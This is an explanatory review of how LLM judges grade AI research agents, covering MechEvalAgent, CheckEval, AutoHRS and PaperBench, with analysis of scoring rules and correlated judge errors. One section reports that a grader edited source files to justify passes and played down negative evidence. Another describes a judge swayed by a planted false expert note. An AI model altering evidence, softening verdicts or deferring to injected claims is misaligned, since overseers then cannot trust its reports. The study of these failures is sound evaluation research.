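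If MechEvalAgent alone failed the project in most of the 18 to 21 disagreements on C3, more than a third of the 51 extra issues are about repeated code. These may be fair comments on style, but they matter much less than the undisclosed subset in the acronym project.

Experimental evidence suggests that people accept a model's answers too easily. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers sort quotations from community conversations into themes. Some worked alone, and others saw a language model's suggested labels. Those who saw suggestions adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed, and the model scored significantly higher when graded against their labels. The suggestions also made workers more confident, but not faster.

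MechEvalAgent's experts should have been harder to sway than these crowdworkers, because they knew the field, many of the items have fairly definite answers, and they had to reach their verdicts independently. The crowdworker experiment is still a good reason to put more weight on blind grading than on ratings.

Detail can raise a rating too. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes an experiment in which people rated the quality of reviews of scientific papers. The experimenters had padded some of the reviews with useless text, and these got an average score of 4.29, compared with 3.73 for the short originals. This suggests that a long, specific rationale could get a better rating than an equally correct short one. It is not a reason to dismiss MechEvalAgent's rationales, because their details are often useful.

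A better test would be to mix the 51 extra issues with some invented ones and have experts who had not worked on the system check each against the code. The share of invented issues they accepted would show how easily a plausible rationale persuades them.

### Grading without code or without execution

To test how much running code helped MechEvalAgent, Bai and colleagues tried two restricted versions. One was given only the final write-up, while the other was given the whole repository, including the plan and code, but could not run anything. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average, and both versions marked far too many items as fails, especially those on replication and generalisability.

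An agreement of 45% is worse than tossing a coin, and far worse than passing everything. A likely explanation is that the checklist had no suitable answer for the grader to choose, since it would be surprising if a capable language model learned so little from reading a whole repository. GT1 requires at least one successful example on a new model, which a grader that can't run models can't produce. It can only guess "pass" or answer "fail" for lack of evidence. Adding a third option, "cannot tell", might remove many of these false fails.

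The version that saw only the write-up had to answer C1 to C4, on whether individual blocks of code run, are correct and are necessary, even though most of the code was missing. A human reviewer with only a paper would never have to answer such questions, but Bai and colleagues kept them because some human repositories include code snippets in their documentation.

The three versions also did not answer the same items. The version without execution skipped all the consistency and instruction-following items, because the full system doesn't run code for those. This removed CS1 to CS5, where agreement was very high, and kept C3, where it was very low. Some of the drop from 82.5% to 45% may therefore come from the choice of items. A fairer comparison would use the full system's agreement on the same ten items.

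The experiment shows that this checklist needs a grader that can run code. It is much weaker evidence about how many flaws a careful reader could find in a paper, because measuring that would require questions the reader can answer from the paper alone.

### Three runs, and one fail is enough

Because a project has to pass an item in all three gradings, MechEvalAgent is better at catching flaws that it notices only occasionally, but its false alarms also add up. If each run wrongly fails sound work 5% of the time, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one wrong fail is

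$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

Majority voting, which fails an item only if at least two runs fail it, has the opposite effect. The table also includes a hypothetical flaw that a single run misses 30% of the time.

| Rule | Sound work wrongly failed | Flaw missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 5% | 30% |
| One fail in three is enough | 14% | 3% |
| Two fails in three are needed | 0.7% | 22% |

Real runs are not independent, because the same model tends to misread the same item in the same way. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between votes from identical LLM judges at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. In a standard model of correlated votes, a correlation of 0.7 would raise the 5% to about 7% instead of 14%. Majority voting would also help much less than the table suggests, because a grader that misunderstands C3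 in one run will usually misunderstand it in the others.

On most checklist items, all three of MechEvalAgent's runs gave the same answer for over 90% of projects. Bai and colleagues attribute the disagreements partly to the checklist, which can't anticipate every situation and so leaves room for separate runs to interpret an item differently.

Agreement with the experts rose to 89.4% under majority voting. The failure rate on CS5 stayed at 80%, which is further evidence that the statistics really are missing. But the rise in agreement does not prove that majority voting is more accurate. The experts passed most items, so nearly any change that turns fails into passes will raise agreement. If some of those fails were real flaws that the experts had missed, majority voting made MechEvalAgent less accurate while raising its agreement with them.

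The choice of rule also depends on what happens after a fail. Counting a fail from any run makes sense if a person will look at each one, but majority voting is safer if a fail has automatic consequences. Bai and colleagues sensibly propose that a person review the items on which the runs differ.

### Faults in the grader

Bai and colleagues noticed that Claude Code, the agent behind all the graders, tended to avoid giving negative feedback. It was likely to use ambiguity in an item to justify a pass, and it sometimes played down negative evidence when the instructions were unclear about how to treat a failure.

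This seems to conflict with MechEvalAgent finding 118 issues to the experts' 87. MechEvalAgent may have been lenient on questions of judgement but strict on mechanical ones, such as whether two blocks of code are the same. The experts had limited time and may also have skipped some of the mechanical checks. If MechEvalAgent was lenient on questions of judgement, such as whether an author has justified a key choice, its passes on those items deserve the most suspicion.

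The edits to source files in early runs were a more serious fault, because a grader that changes a file to justify a pass destroys the evidence needed to correct that verdict. Besides rewriting the prompts, Bai and colleagues restricted which files the graders could access and detected edits with version control, which records every change to a file. These protections are more dependable than instructions, which the grader had already ignored.

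A rationale can also contradict its verdict, as in the C3 fails for blocks that the grader itself described as corrections. Readers can spot this in the rationale but not in a table of passes and fails. A second model could probably catch many such cases by reading each rationale with the checklist item and predicting the verdict.

Other agent judges have a similar problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that used tools to inspect the same database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. One had also received a false note from a supposed expert who had screened the work in advance. Despite the evidence it had found, that judge deferred to the note and failed the migration with a score of 0.70, while the other judge gave it 0.99.

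A research agent's own write-up could have a similar influence in the opposite direction, by confidently describing a poor result as a success. In the indirect-object project, the phrase "strongly supports" did not mislead the consistency grader, but a subtler exaggeration might have. This is a good reason to withhold the write-up from the replicator, as MechEvalAgent does.

### Published circuits as a standard

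Ten of the projects replicated published findings, but it is unclear how far to trust the publications. Haklay and colleagues argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that published circuits are an incomplete standard, and that an agent can match them without doing good research.

A research agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 was asked to explain what each component does in six known circuits. These included the circuits for indirect objects, acronyms and comparing years, which are also among MechEvalAgent's replication tasks. The agent designed its own experiments and used its tools about 14 times per component. OpenAI's GPT-5, acting as an LLM judge, then matched each explanation to one of the roles the original researchers had described.

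The agent did fairly well, but a much simpler system did about as well. That system received a fixed set of experimental results and explained them in a single attempt. The agent had tested its hypotheses on new sentences and revised them, but the score compared only final answers, so it didn't measure this work. The score is also inflated when there are few roles to choose from. The circuit that compares years has only two, so a judge that matched explanations at random would be right half the time.

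Some mismatches came from errors in the published descriptions. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, as a "previous token" head, meaning that it attends to the token (a word or word fragment) just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary pieces of text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

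Haklay and colleagues found a similar problem in a circuit that tracks which object is in which box. The original study describes 40 of the circuit's heads as fetching the correct object. When they tested these heads on 500 examples, 28 of the 40 attended most to the correct object less than half the time, and one did so in only 2% of examples. An agent that described this head accurately would lose points for disagreeing with the paper.

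The other part of their objection is that the models may remember published results. Both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of remembering the indirect-object circuit, so the agent and its judge may both have had the answer in advance. Even without remembering a circuit, a model can guess well. Claude did not recognise the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, but still described a mechanism much like the published one.

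Published circuits are incomplete, but this is less of a problem for MechEvalAgent than for a system that grades projects by matching their results to those circuits. MechEvalAgent uses a checklist to check whether a project's own evidence supports its conclusions. The indirect-object project reached the same conclusion as the literature but failed because its own test, which gave −4.2%, did not support that conclusion.

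Memory is harder to rule out. The replicator uses the same model as the original research agent, so hiding the write-up doesn't hide what the model learned about the published circuit in training. When the replicator reaches the same conclusion, some of that agreement could come from what both already knew. The graders check the rerun for outside information, but Haklay and colleagues found that Claude rarely used the original paper's terminology even on a circuit it remembered, so remembered information would be easy to miss. The human experts may also know these famous circuits. Shared knowledge could be one reason agreement was highest on replications, though the replications' clear goals and small codebases are a simpler explanation.

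Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it looks, called KQ, and another that determines what information it passes on, called OV. They swapped each set separately and defined the distance between two heads as

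$$\operatorname{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the model's probabilities for the next token. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their group and far from the rest. They scored this from −1 to 1 on five of the circuits. Random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the published groups between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07 on average.

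Groups that scored well on this test also tended to match the published ones, except for the indirect-object circuit in Pythia-160M, where the scores had almost no relationship to how well the groups matched. A grader like MechEvalAgent could run such a test on a circuit that has no published answer. But the test only checks whether an agent has grouped the heads sensibly, so a person or another model would still have to judge whether the agent's description of each group is correct.

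## CheckEval and AutoHRS: yes-or-no questions instead of overall scores

Many LLM judges give an overall score, such as a rating from 1 to 5 for coherence. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024; presented at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in 2025) replaces the score with a list of yes-or-no questions and averages the answers. It tests this method on short summaries and chat replies, not on research. AutoHRS, released in November 2026, uses a similar method to grade the ideas, experiment plans and papers of AI research agents.

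### Why a 1-to-5 score varies

Two graders can notice the same faults in a summary and still score its coherence differently, because coherence covers several qualities and each grader has to decide how much each one counts. If a summary stays on topic but tells events in a confusing order, one grader may give it a 4 for staying on topic, while another gives it a 2 for the confusing order. Graders may also disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. Lee and colleagues suspect that both problems contribute to the low agreement between language models on such scores.

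A yes-or-no question about the order of events deals with the first problem, since it covers only one quality. It also reduces the second problem, because the grader no longer has to choose among five levels, but the grader still has to decide how much disorder is enough for a "no".

### From "coherence" to 23 questions

One of Lee and colleagues' datasets was SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human ratings. Its coherence criterion measures how well a summary holds together as a piece of writing. In a research output, coherence means that the plan, code, results and conclusions agree. This is closer to SummEval's consistency criterion, which measures whether the facts in a summary match those in the article.

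Lee and colleagues first split coherence into three parts by hand and wrote a question for each. They had found that a language model doing this alone often mixed up criteria, such as coherence and fluency.

| Part of coherence | First question, in short |
|---|---|
| Topic | Does the summary stay on its central topic? |
| Logical flow | Does it present information in a logical order? |
| Point of view | Is its point of view consistent with the source's? |

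GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote 7 questions that approach these parts from other angles and 13 more detailed ones. It also checked the list for questions that were repetitive, belonged to another criterion, or would not indicate a better summary if answered "yes". It removed none of the coherence questions, which left 23.

The judge answers the questions together in one prompt, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. A summary with 18 "yes" answers out of 23 would score 0.78. Anyone who doubts the score can look up the five "no" answers, which is much more useful than a bare 4 out of 5. But CheckEval does not ask for rationales, so the reader can't tell from a "no" on logical order which sentence is out of place. One badly placed sentence could also lower the score several times, as the −4.2% did on MechEvalAgent's checklist.

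### How much CheckEval helped

Lee and colleagues used 12 language models as judges, from small open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4 Turbo. Besides SummEval, they used Topical-Chat, which contains chat replies, and QAGS, which tests whether summaries are factually accurate. They mainly compared CheckEval with G-Eval, an earlier method in which the judge gives a single score for each criterion.

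On average, CheckEval's scores matched human ratings better than G-Eval's. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation with human ratings (1 for the same ranking, 0 for no relationship) rose from 0.40 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.48 to 0.55 on Topical-Chat. The gains were largest for models that had done badly with G-Eval. On SummEval, GPT-4o improved from 0.32 to 0.50, while Mistral-Large, the best judge, improved only from 0.52 to 0.55. Mistral-Small got worse on Topical-Chat, falling from 0.58 to 0.47. A strong judge may therefore gain little accuracy from a checklist.

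The paper's main result is that agreement between the models rose by 0.45 on average. This appears to be the average gain in Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but works with more than two graders. Lee and colleagues also report a similar measure, Fleiss' kappa, which rose by only about 0.23 on average. The table gives both measures for all 12 models together.

| Dataset | Measure | G-Eval | CheckEval |
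|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| SummEval | Fleiss' kappa | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Topical-Chat | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Topical-Chat | Fleiss' kappa | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The alpha values for G-Eval are probably wrong. Alpha and kappa should be almost identical on a complete set of yes-or-no answers, as they are for CheckEval. G-Eval also gives a 0 or 1 for one Topical-Chat criterion, groundedness (how well a reply uses the information it was given). Yet for the three largest open models, alpha on this criterion is 0.003 and kappa is 0.73. The gain of 0.23 is therefore a safer estimate than 0.45.

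On groundedness, these three models had a kappa of 0.63 with CheckEval's 26 questions, lower than with a single verdict of 0 or 1. But on the part of QAGS drawn from CNN news, where G-Eval also gives 0 or 1, the checklist raised the same models' kappa from 0.33 to 0.64. Some of the benefit of a checklist evidently comes from having two possible answers instead of five, and how much the extra questions add depends on the criterion.

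People also disagree on the answers. Three graders who answered the relevance questions for 100 summaries had a kappa of 0.53. Agreement can be much higher when the items are concrete. *SLR-Eval* (2026) had two people and several LLM judges check software specifications against 852 yes-or-no criteria. The two people had a kappa of 0.75, and a single LLM judge's kappa with a person averaged 0.74, so on these items an LLM was about as good a second grader as another person.

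Research outputs are harder to grade than summaries or specifications. Lee and colleagues warn that yes-or-no answers may work less well on texts only two or three times longer than theirs, because one half of a text may be good and the other bad. They also found that on some criteria CheckEval gave nearly all poor texts low scores, so its scores did not separate bad texts from terrible ones. A checklist like this might be fine for rejecting bad research but useless for measuring whether a weak research agent is improving.

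### AutoHRS: a checklist made from a human paper

Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, used a checklist to measure how closely AI research agents follow the decisions of human researchers. They took 152 papers chosen for talks at ICLR 2026 and turned each into three tasks, for 456 in total:

- **Idea:** the agent receives summaries of the paper's references and a broad topic, such as "LLM Reasoning", and proposes research ideas.
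- **Experiment plan:** the agent receives the human researchers' idea and designs experiments to test it.
- **Paper:** the agent receives the human idea, plan and findings and writes them up.

Every AutoHRS task starts from the human material, so a poor idea doesn't spoil the plan or the paper. Because the agent never runs an experiment, AutoHRS can't test reproducibility.

For each task, a language model turns the human version into a list of questions, each about whether the agent's version contains a particular element. An idea gets up to 20 questions, and a plan or paper up to 27. Human annotators removed or rewrote questions that were vague or too general. An LLM judge then answers each question Yes (1 point), Partial (0.5) or No (0) and explains its answer in at most 25 words.

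AutoHRS averages the answers within each group of questions and then combines the groups using weights. The formula for an idea is

$$S_{\text{idea}} = 0.20\,S_{\text{problem}} + 0.25\,S_{\text{gap}} + 0.25\,S_{\text{motivation}} + 0.30\,S_{\text{method}}$$

where the gap is what earlier work left unsolved and the motivation is the reason to expect the new method to work.

The agent scored 0.36 for experiment plans and 0.65 for papers. Its ideas averaged 0.15, or 0.29 counting only the best idea for each paper. Si and colleagues sensibly ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model whose training data ended before the papers appeared, so that it couldn't remember the answers. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the best current agents would do.

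To test the checklist, Si and colleagues had three people rate how well the agent's work matched the human version in 20 randomly chosen examples, on a scale from 0 to 4. They also had three language models each give a single score on the same scale. The table shows each grader's rank correlation with the average human rating.

| Grader | Ideas | Experiment plans | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoHRS checklist | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
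| GPT-6 Astra, single score | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, single score | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.8, single score | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The checklist has the highest correlation on all three tasks, but it beats the best single-score judge by only 0.04 to 0.08. With 20 examples, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.70 is about 0.37 to 0.87, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

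The comparison is also biased towards the checklist. Si and colleagues found that equal weights gave a fairly low correlation with human ratings, so they searched for the weights that gave the highest correlation. They don't describe testing those weights on separate examples. If they chose the weights and calculated the correlations using the same 20 examples, the reported correlations are too high. The single-score judges had no such adjustment. The three raters had also helped to edit the checklists, which may have led them to apply the same criteria in their own ratings. A fair test would fix the weights first and then use new examples and new raters.

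### A good idea can score low

A "Yes" in AutoHRS means the agent's work resembles the human paper. Suppose an agent identifies the same problem and the same gap as the human researchers, but proposes an entirely different method for different reasons. It can score at most 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45, even if its method would work better. An agent that copied a mistake from the human plan would get full marks for the item covering that mistake.

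The human ratings can't reveal this problem, because the raters also judged resemblance. A correlation of 0.70 means the checklist is fairly good at measuring how similar two ideas are, but it isn't evidence about which idea is better.

Si and colleagues have a reasonable defence, which is that testing a new idea can take months of experiments, while a successful human paper is available immediately. Resemblance is also more informative for some items than others. If the human researchers compared their method with the obvious rival and the agent's plan doesn't, the plan probably has a real weakness. But two good researchers who start with the same references and the topic "LLM Reasoning" could easily have different ideas.

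The results suggest that the low scores for ideas partly reflect this freedom. Scores rose steadily as Si and colleagues made the topic more specific. They were also much higher for empirical analyses (0.49) than for papers that introduce benchmarks (0.18), perhaps because there are many reasonable ways to design a benchmark. Si and colleagues did not give the tasks to a second group of human researchers, who might also have scored about 0.3, so we can't tell whether the agent's 0.29 is a bad score.

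### What a checklist leaves out

A fixed list can miss the one flaw that matters, such as the near-copies of training reviews in the spelling project's test set. A judge giving an overall score can take an unexpected flaw into account, although it may not notice the flaw.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, found that LLM judges can miss more omissions when they split an answer into separate claims. The judges compared answers to factual questions with a reference answer. Some answers were correct but contained only half of the reference's content, and the judges were supposed to label these as partly supported. GPT-4.1 did so for 16% of them when it checked each claim separately, compared with about 47% when it used an overall rubric. Every claim in an incomplete answer may be true, so checking only those claims doesn't reveal what is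 missing.

Splitting the reference into claims worked much better. GPT-4.1 then recognised 87% of the incomplete answers, because it had a list of everything the answer should contain. Splitting the answer was still useful for catching common misconceptions, which it did at least as well as the overall rubric.

AutoHRS also makes its list from a reference, the human paper, so it should be good at detecting what an agent left out. But Zhang's experiment shows that using a list made from a reference means penalising any departure from it, including harmless ones. Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand, and nine that had counted as incomplete now counted as fully supported because everything in them was correct. With these labels, splitting the reference became the least accurate method for all three judges tested, though the differences were only a few answers.

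Checklists do not always help, even when they are written for the task. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways and tested them with eight judges. They used a checklist only on items where a judge gave inconsistent verdicts without one. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when judges chose the better of two answers, but in none when they scored a single answer, which is closer to grading a research output.

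Furuhashi and colleagues then removed items one at a time from checklists that had reduced agreement with people. For about 40% of the items, removing the item improved agreement, though usually only slightly. Most of these items looked reasonable, and many matched criteria that people had written. The human ratings may have been inconsistent, or the raters may have cared about other things. A list of sensible questions may not reproduce human ratings, so developers have to test it.

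### Yes, no or partial

Mixed evidence is hard to grade with only "Yes" or "No", as MechEvalAgent's developers found with borderline items. An experiment might have five training runs but no error bars, or support its conclusion on only two of three datasets. A "Partial" option allows for such cases, but it is ambiguous. In AutoHRS it can mean that the agent included only part of an element, described it vaguely, or proposed something closely related. Two judges could agree about what a plan contains and still disagree about whether it deserves a "Partial" or a "No".

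*ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared grading with and without partial credit on reports by agents that search the web and write long answers. It used macro F1, which averages how well the judge identifies each possible answer, to measure agreement between LLM judges and people. Macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 without partial credit, when there were two possible answers, and 0.53 to 0.57 with it, when there were three.

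Partial credit did worse, but by less than the raw difference of 20 points suggests, because a random guess is less likely to be right with three options than with two. If all answers were equally common, guessing would score about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three. Judges with two options got about halfway from the guessing score to perfect agreement, and those with three got about a third of the way.

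A third answer causes fewer problems when its meaning is clear. In *SLR-Eval*, judges could separate requirements that a specification contradicted from those it simply didn't meet. This reduced average agreement between judges only slightly, from 94.1% to 92.3%. A "cannot tell" option might work similarly well for grading research.

The rule for converting uncertain answers into a score also matters. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on how agents use software tools, GPT-5.4 gave the middle verdict of 0.5 in 28% of cases. Converting every 0.5 into a yes or no produced a ranking of judges with almost no relationship to the original. The paper interprets this as evidence that the middle verdict carries information. But the conversion always counted a 0.5 as correct, which gave the biggest advantage to the judges that used 0.5 most often. The result therefore supports publishing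 the conversion rule more than it supports keeping the middle verdict.

### When judges agree on the wrong answer

CheckEval improved agreement between models more than agreement with people, which is a reason for caution because models can share the same mistakes. A single judge can also agree with itself and be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (June 2026), for which Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges, found this in Qwen 3 8B. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same problem, favouring one position about 62.5% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias.

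Accuracy on one kind of task also poorly predicted accuracy on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges at matching human preferences between chatbot answers, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Checking research is more like JudgeBench, so good results on summaries or chat replies are weak evidence that a judge can find errors in an experiment.

Much of the gap that Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench, between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48, probably comes from ties rather than from kappa's correction for chance. The agreement figures leave out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them. With two equally common answers, correcting for chance would turn 85% agreement into a kappa of 0.70.

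Their experiment did not measure whether different judges make the same mistakes, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 short questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 questions, whereas independent judges would have done so on fewer than one. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with

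$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable, since Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree.

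Models also make the same errors as each other when they grade with rubrics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. When Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. In all seven datasets that used graded levels, the models agreed more with each other than with people, partly because the models were usually stricter than the human raters.

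Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern whether the LLM judges saw one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. Asking separate questions therefore doesn't make the errors independent, and neither does adding more judges of the same kind. Rerunning the code can help more than adding another judge's vote, because it gives the judge new evidence about whether the reported result is real.

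## PaperBench and later benchmarks: who writes the items and how answers are added up

PaperBench tests how well AI agents can replicate published machine-learning papers from scratch, using an LLM judge to grade their work on pass-or-fail items. OpenAI released it in April 2025, and later benchmarks for research agents have built on it. It has 8,316 items for 20 papers, so the final score depends heavily on who writes the items and how the answers are added up.

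### Rebuilding a paper from scratch

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses papers selected for talks or spotlights at ICML 2024. An agent receives a paper and some clarifications from its authors. It must write all the code itself, without looking at the authors' code or the checklist, and supply one script that runs every experiment. The benchmark then copies the agent's files to a fresh machine and runs the script.

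The judge only reads what this run produced, whereas MechEvalAgent's graders rerun code. Only reading makes grading simpler, and a judge without tools can't edit a project's files.

There are three types of item:

| Type | Question | Items | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written | Does the code correctly implement this step? | 3,674 | Documentation, source code, script |
| Code run | Did the script carry out this step? | 4,076 | The same, plus the execution log |
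| Result matched | Do the outputs agree with this finding in the paper? | 566 | Documentation, script, log and output files, but no source code |

A result item for one paper tests whether removing part of a forecasting method lowers its score in every set-up. A related "code run" item only requires that the evaluation ran and recorded the scores.

Two engineers drafted each checklist, and one of the paper's authors corrected it over several rounds. They kept splitting requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. Each checklist took tens of hours. Only 20 of the 42 authors OpenAI contacted agreed to take part. An author knows which details the paper left out and which experiments matter most. But choosing the items and weights still takes judgement, and Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of each checklist would be equally valid.

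### How accurate the judge was

Grading one attempt by hand also took experts tens of hours. The main judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, cost about $66 per attempt. It grades one item at a time, and if the code is too long for its prompt, it first picks the most relevant files.

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers that people had graded with the same checklists. They report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is perfect.

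| Judge | Code written | Code run | Result matched | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| o1 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The judges did best on results and worst on code. This makes sense because comparing numbers in an output file with those in a paper is much easier than finding a mistake by reading code. The 0.94 for results may be based on few items, since only 7% of PaperBench's items are about results. As in MechEvalAgent's comparison, the figures don't show how often two experts would disagree.

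Unfortunately, the agents earned almost all their points on the code items, where the judge was least reliable:

| Who did the replication | Code written | Code run | Result matched | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1, prevented from stopping early | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Best human attempts, three papers only | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

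The people had or were working towards PhDs in machine learning and spent 48 hours on each paper, but even they matched few results. The agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes out of an allowed 12 hours, so most can't have attempted the full experiments.

### How a tree of answers becomes one score

PaperBench arranges each checklist as a tree. The whole paper is at the top, its main contributions are the branches, and the pass-or-fail items are at the ends. Every branch and item has a weight for its importance relative to its neighbours. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it:

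$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $S_i$ is the score of each part and $w_i$ is its weight. The same calculation, repeated up to the top of the tree, gives the overall score.

Suppose an agent has to replicate an invented paper on the spelling project. The paper reports that spelling correction raises a classifier's accuracy by six points, and that the gain also appears on hotel reviews.

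| Branch and its weight | Item | Type | Weight in branch | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (2) | The spelling corrector follows the paper | Code written | 1 | Pass |
| Method (2) | The classifier follows the paper | Code written | 1 | Pass |
| Main experiment (3) | The code trains five times with correction and five without | Code written | 1 | Pass |
| Main experiment (3) | All ten runs finish and save their accuracy | Code run | 1 | Pass |
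| Main experiment (3) | Correction adds about six points | Result matched | 2 | Fail |
| Hotel reviews (1) | The code tests both versions on hotel reviews | Code written | 1 | Pass |
| Hotel reviews (1) | The test finishes and saves its results | Code run | 1 | Pass |
| Hotel reviews (1) | Correction also helps here | Result matched | 2 | Fail |

The method branch scores 1, and the other two score 2/4, or 0.5, each. The overall score is

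$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5}{6} \approx 67\%$$

The agent gets two-thirds of the marks without reproducing either finding, even though the result items count double. The same happened in the real benchmark, where o1 scored 24.4% while matching essentially no results. That score is only possible if code items carry roughly half the total weight.

Starace and colleagues gave partial credit so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. The 67% can also be defended, because PaperBench treats the paper as correct, so a perfect replication would fail both result items if the published gain was a fluke. But a reader who sees only the overall score can't tell whether an agent's experiment contradicted the paper or never ran, so the three types of item should be reported separately.

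Another advantage of the tree is that splitting a requirement into smaller items doesn't increase its weight. One PaperBench checklist has 1,963 items, of which 1,815 are about running code. In a simple average, those items would make up 92% of the score. In a tree, a branch with a weight of 1 out of 6 counts for a sixth of the score whether it has three items or three hundred. A tree would have helped with MechEvalAgent's indirect-object project, in which a single bad number contributed to three fails.

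The tree doesn't formally record which items depend on others. An agent can therefore get credit for finishing ten training runs even if a mistake in the classifier made those runs meaningless. Starace and colleagues suggest recording these dependencies in future checklists.

### A score of 93% without running the code

Reported scores on PaperBench Code-Dev have more than doubled since 2025. This cheaper version of PaperBench keeps only the code items and never runs the code. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4% on it. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 93.0% that the Qwen team reported for its model Qwen3.8-Max.

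Agents have clearly become much better at writing the code that a paper describes. But as Lin and colleagues point out, the 93.0% is not evidence that the code runs or gives the right results. Starace and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between o1's scores on the two versions.

The code for almost all 20 papers is also available online. Starace and colleagues thought their 2025 models were too old to have learned much from it, but warned that later models might. Some of the rise could therefore come from later models having memorised the code.

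### When every item has to pass

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes a benchmark that covers professional work in 12 fields, including research. It has 600 levels, with an average of 27 human-written items each. Its scoring rule is much stricter, since work passes a level only if it passes every item, so an agent can't make up for a missing result with a lot of tidy code.

The problem is that this rule magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a checklist has 20 items, and a judge correctly passes each item of a sound project 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that a sound project passes is

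$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

With 27 items, only 25% of sound projects would pass. For 90% to pass a 20-item checklist, the judge would have to be right about 99.5% of the time on each item.

Averaging has the opposite weakness. A second hypothetical project is sound except for one fatal flaw, which the judge misses 30% of the time. The table compares three rules. For the last rule, the flaw is assumed to fall under one of five items marked as critical.

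| Rule | Sound project | Project with one fatal flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 items | Scores 95% on average | Scores 92% on average |
| All 20 items must pass | Passes 36% of the time | Passes 11% of the time |
| Only 5 critical items must pass | Passes 77% of the time | Passes 24% of the time |

The average barely separates the two projects. Requiring every item to pass keeps out most flawed work, but it also rejects nearly two-thirds of sound work. A short list of critical items, reported alongside the average, seems a better compromise, but someone has to decide in advance which flaws would be fatal. Real mistakes are not independent, so more sound projects would pass than these figures suggest.

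The exam uses very specific items to try to keep mistakes rare. For each item, its author states a single expected outcome and the evidence needed to verify it, and an agent judge checks the submitted files against that. An accuracy of 99.5% is plausible for an item about the total in a spreadsheet, but much less plausible for one that needs judgement, like MechEvalAgent's CS4 on key design choices.

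The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. This score understates how often it passed the levels it attempted, because the levels come in sequences of five, and after an agent fails one, the rest of that sequence counts as failed too. An agent that passed 76% of the levels it attempted would pass about 48% of all levels and complete about 26% of the sequences. Claude Code completed 23.3% of the sequences, so it probably passed around three-quarters of the levels it attempted.

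### Two scores for the same work

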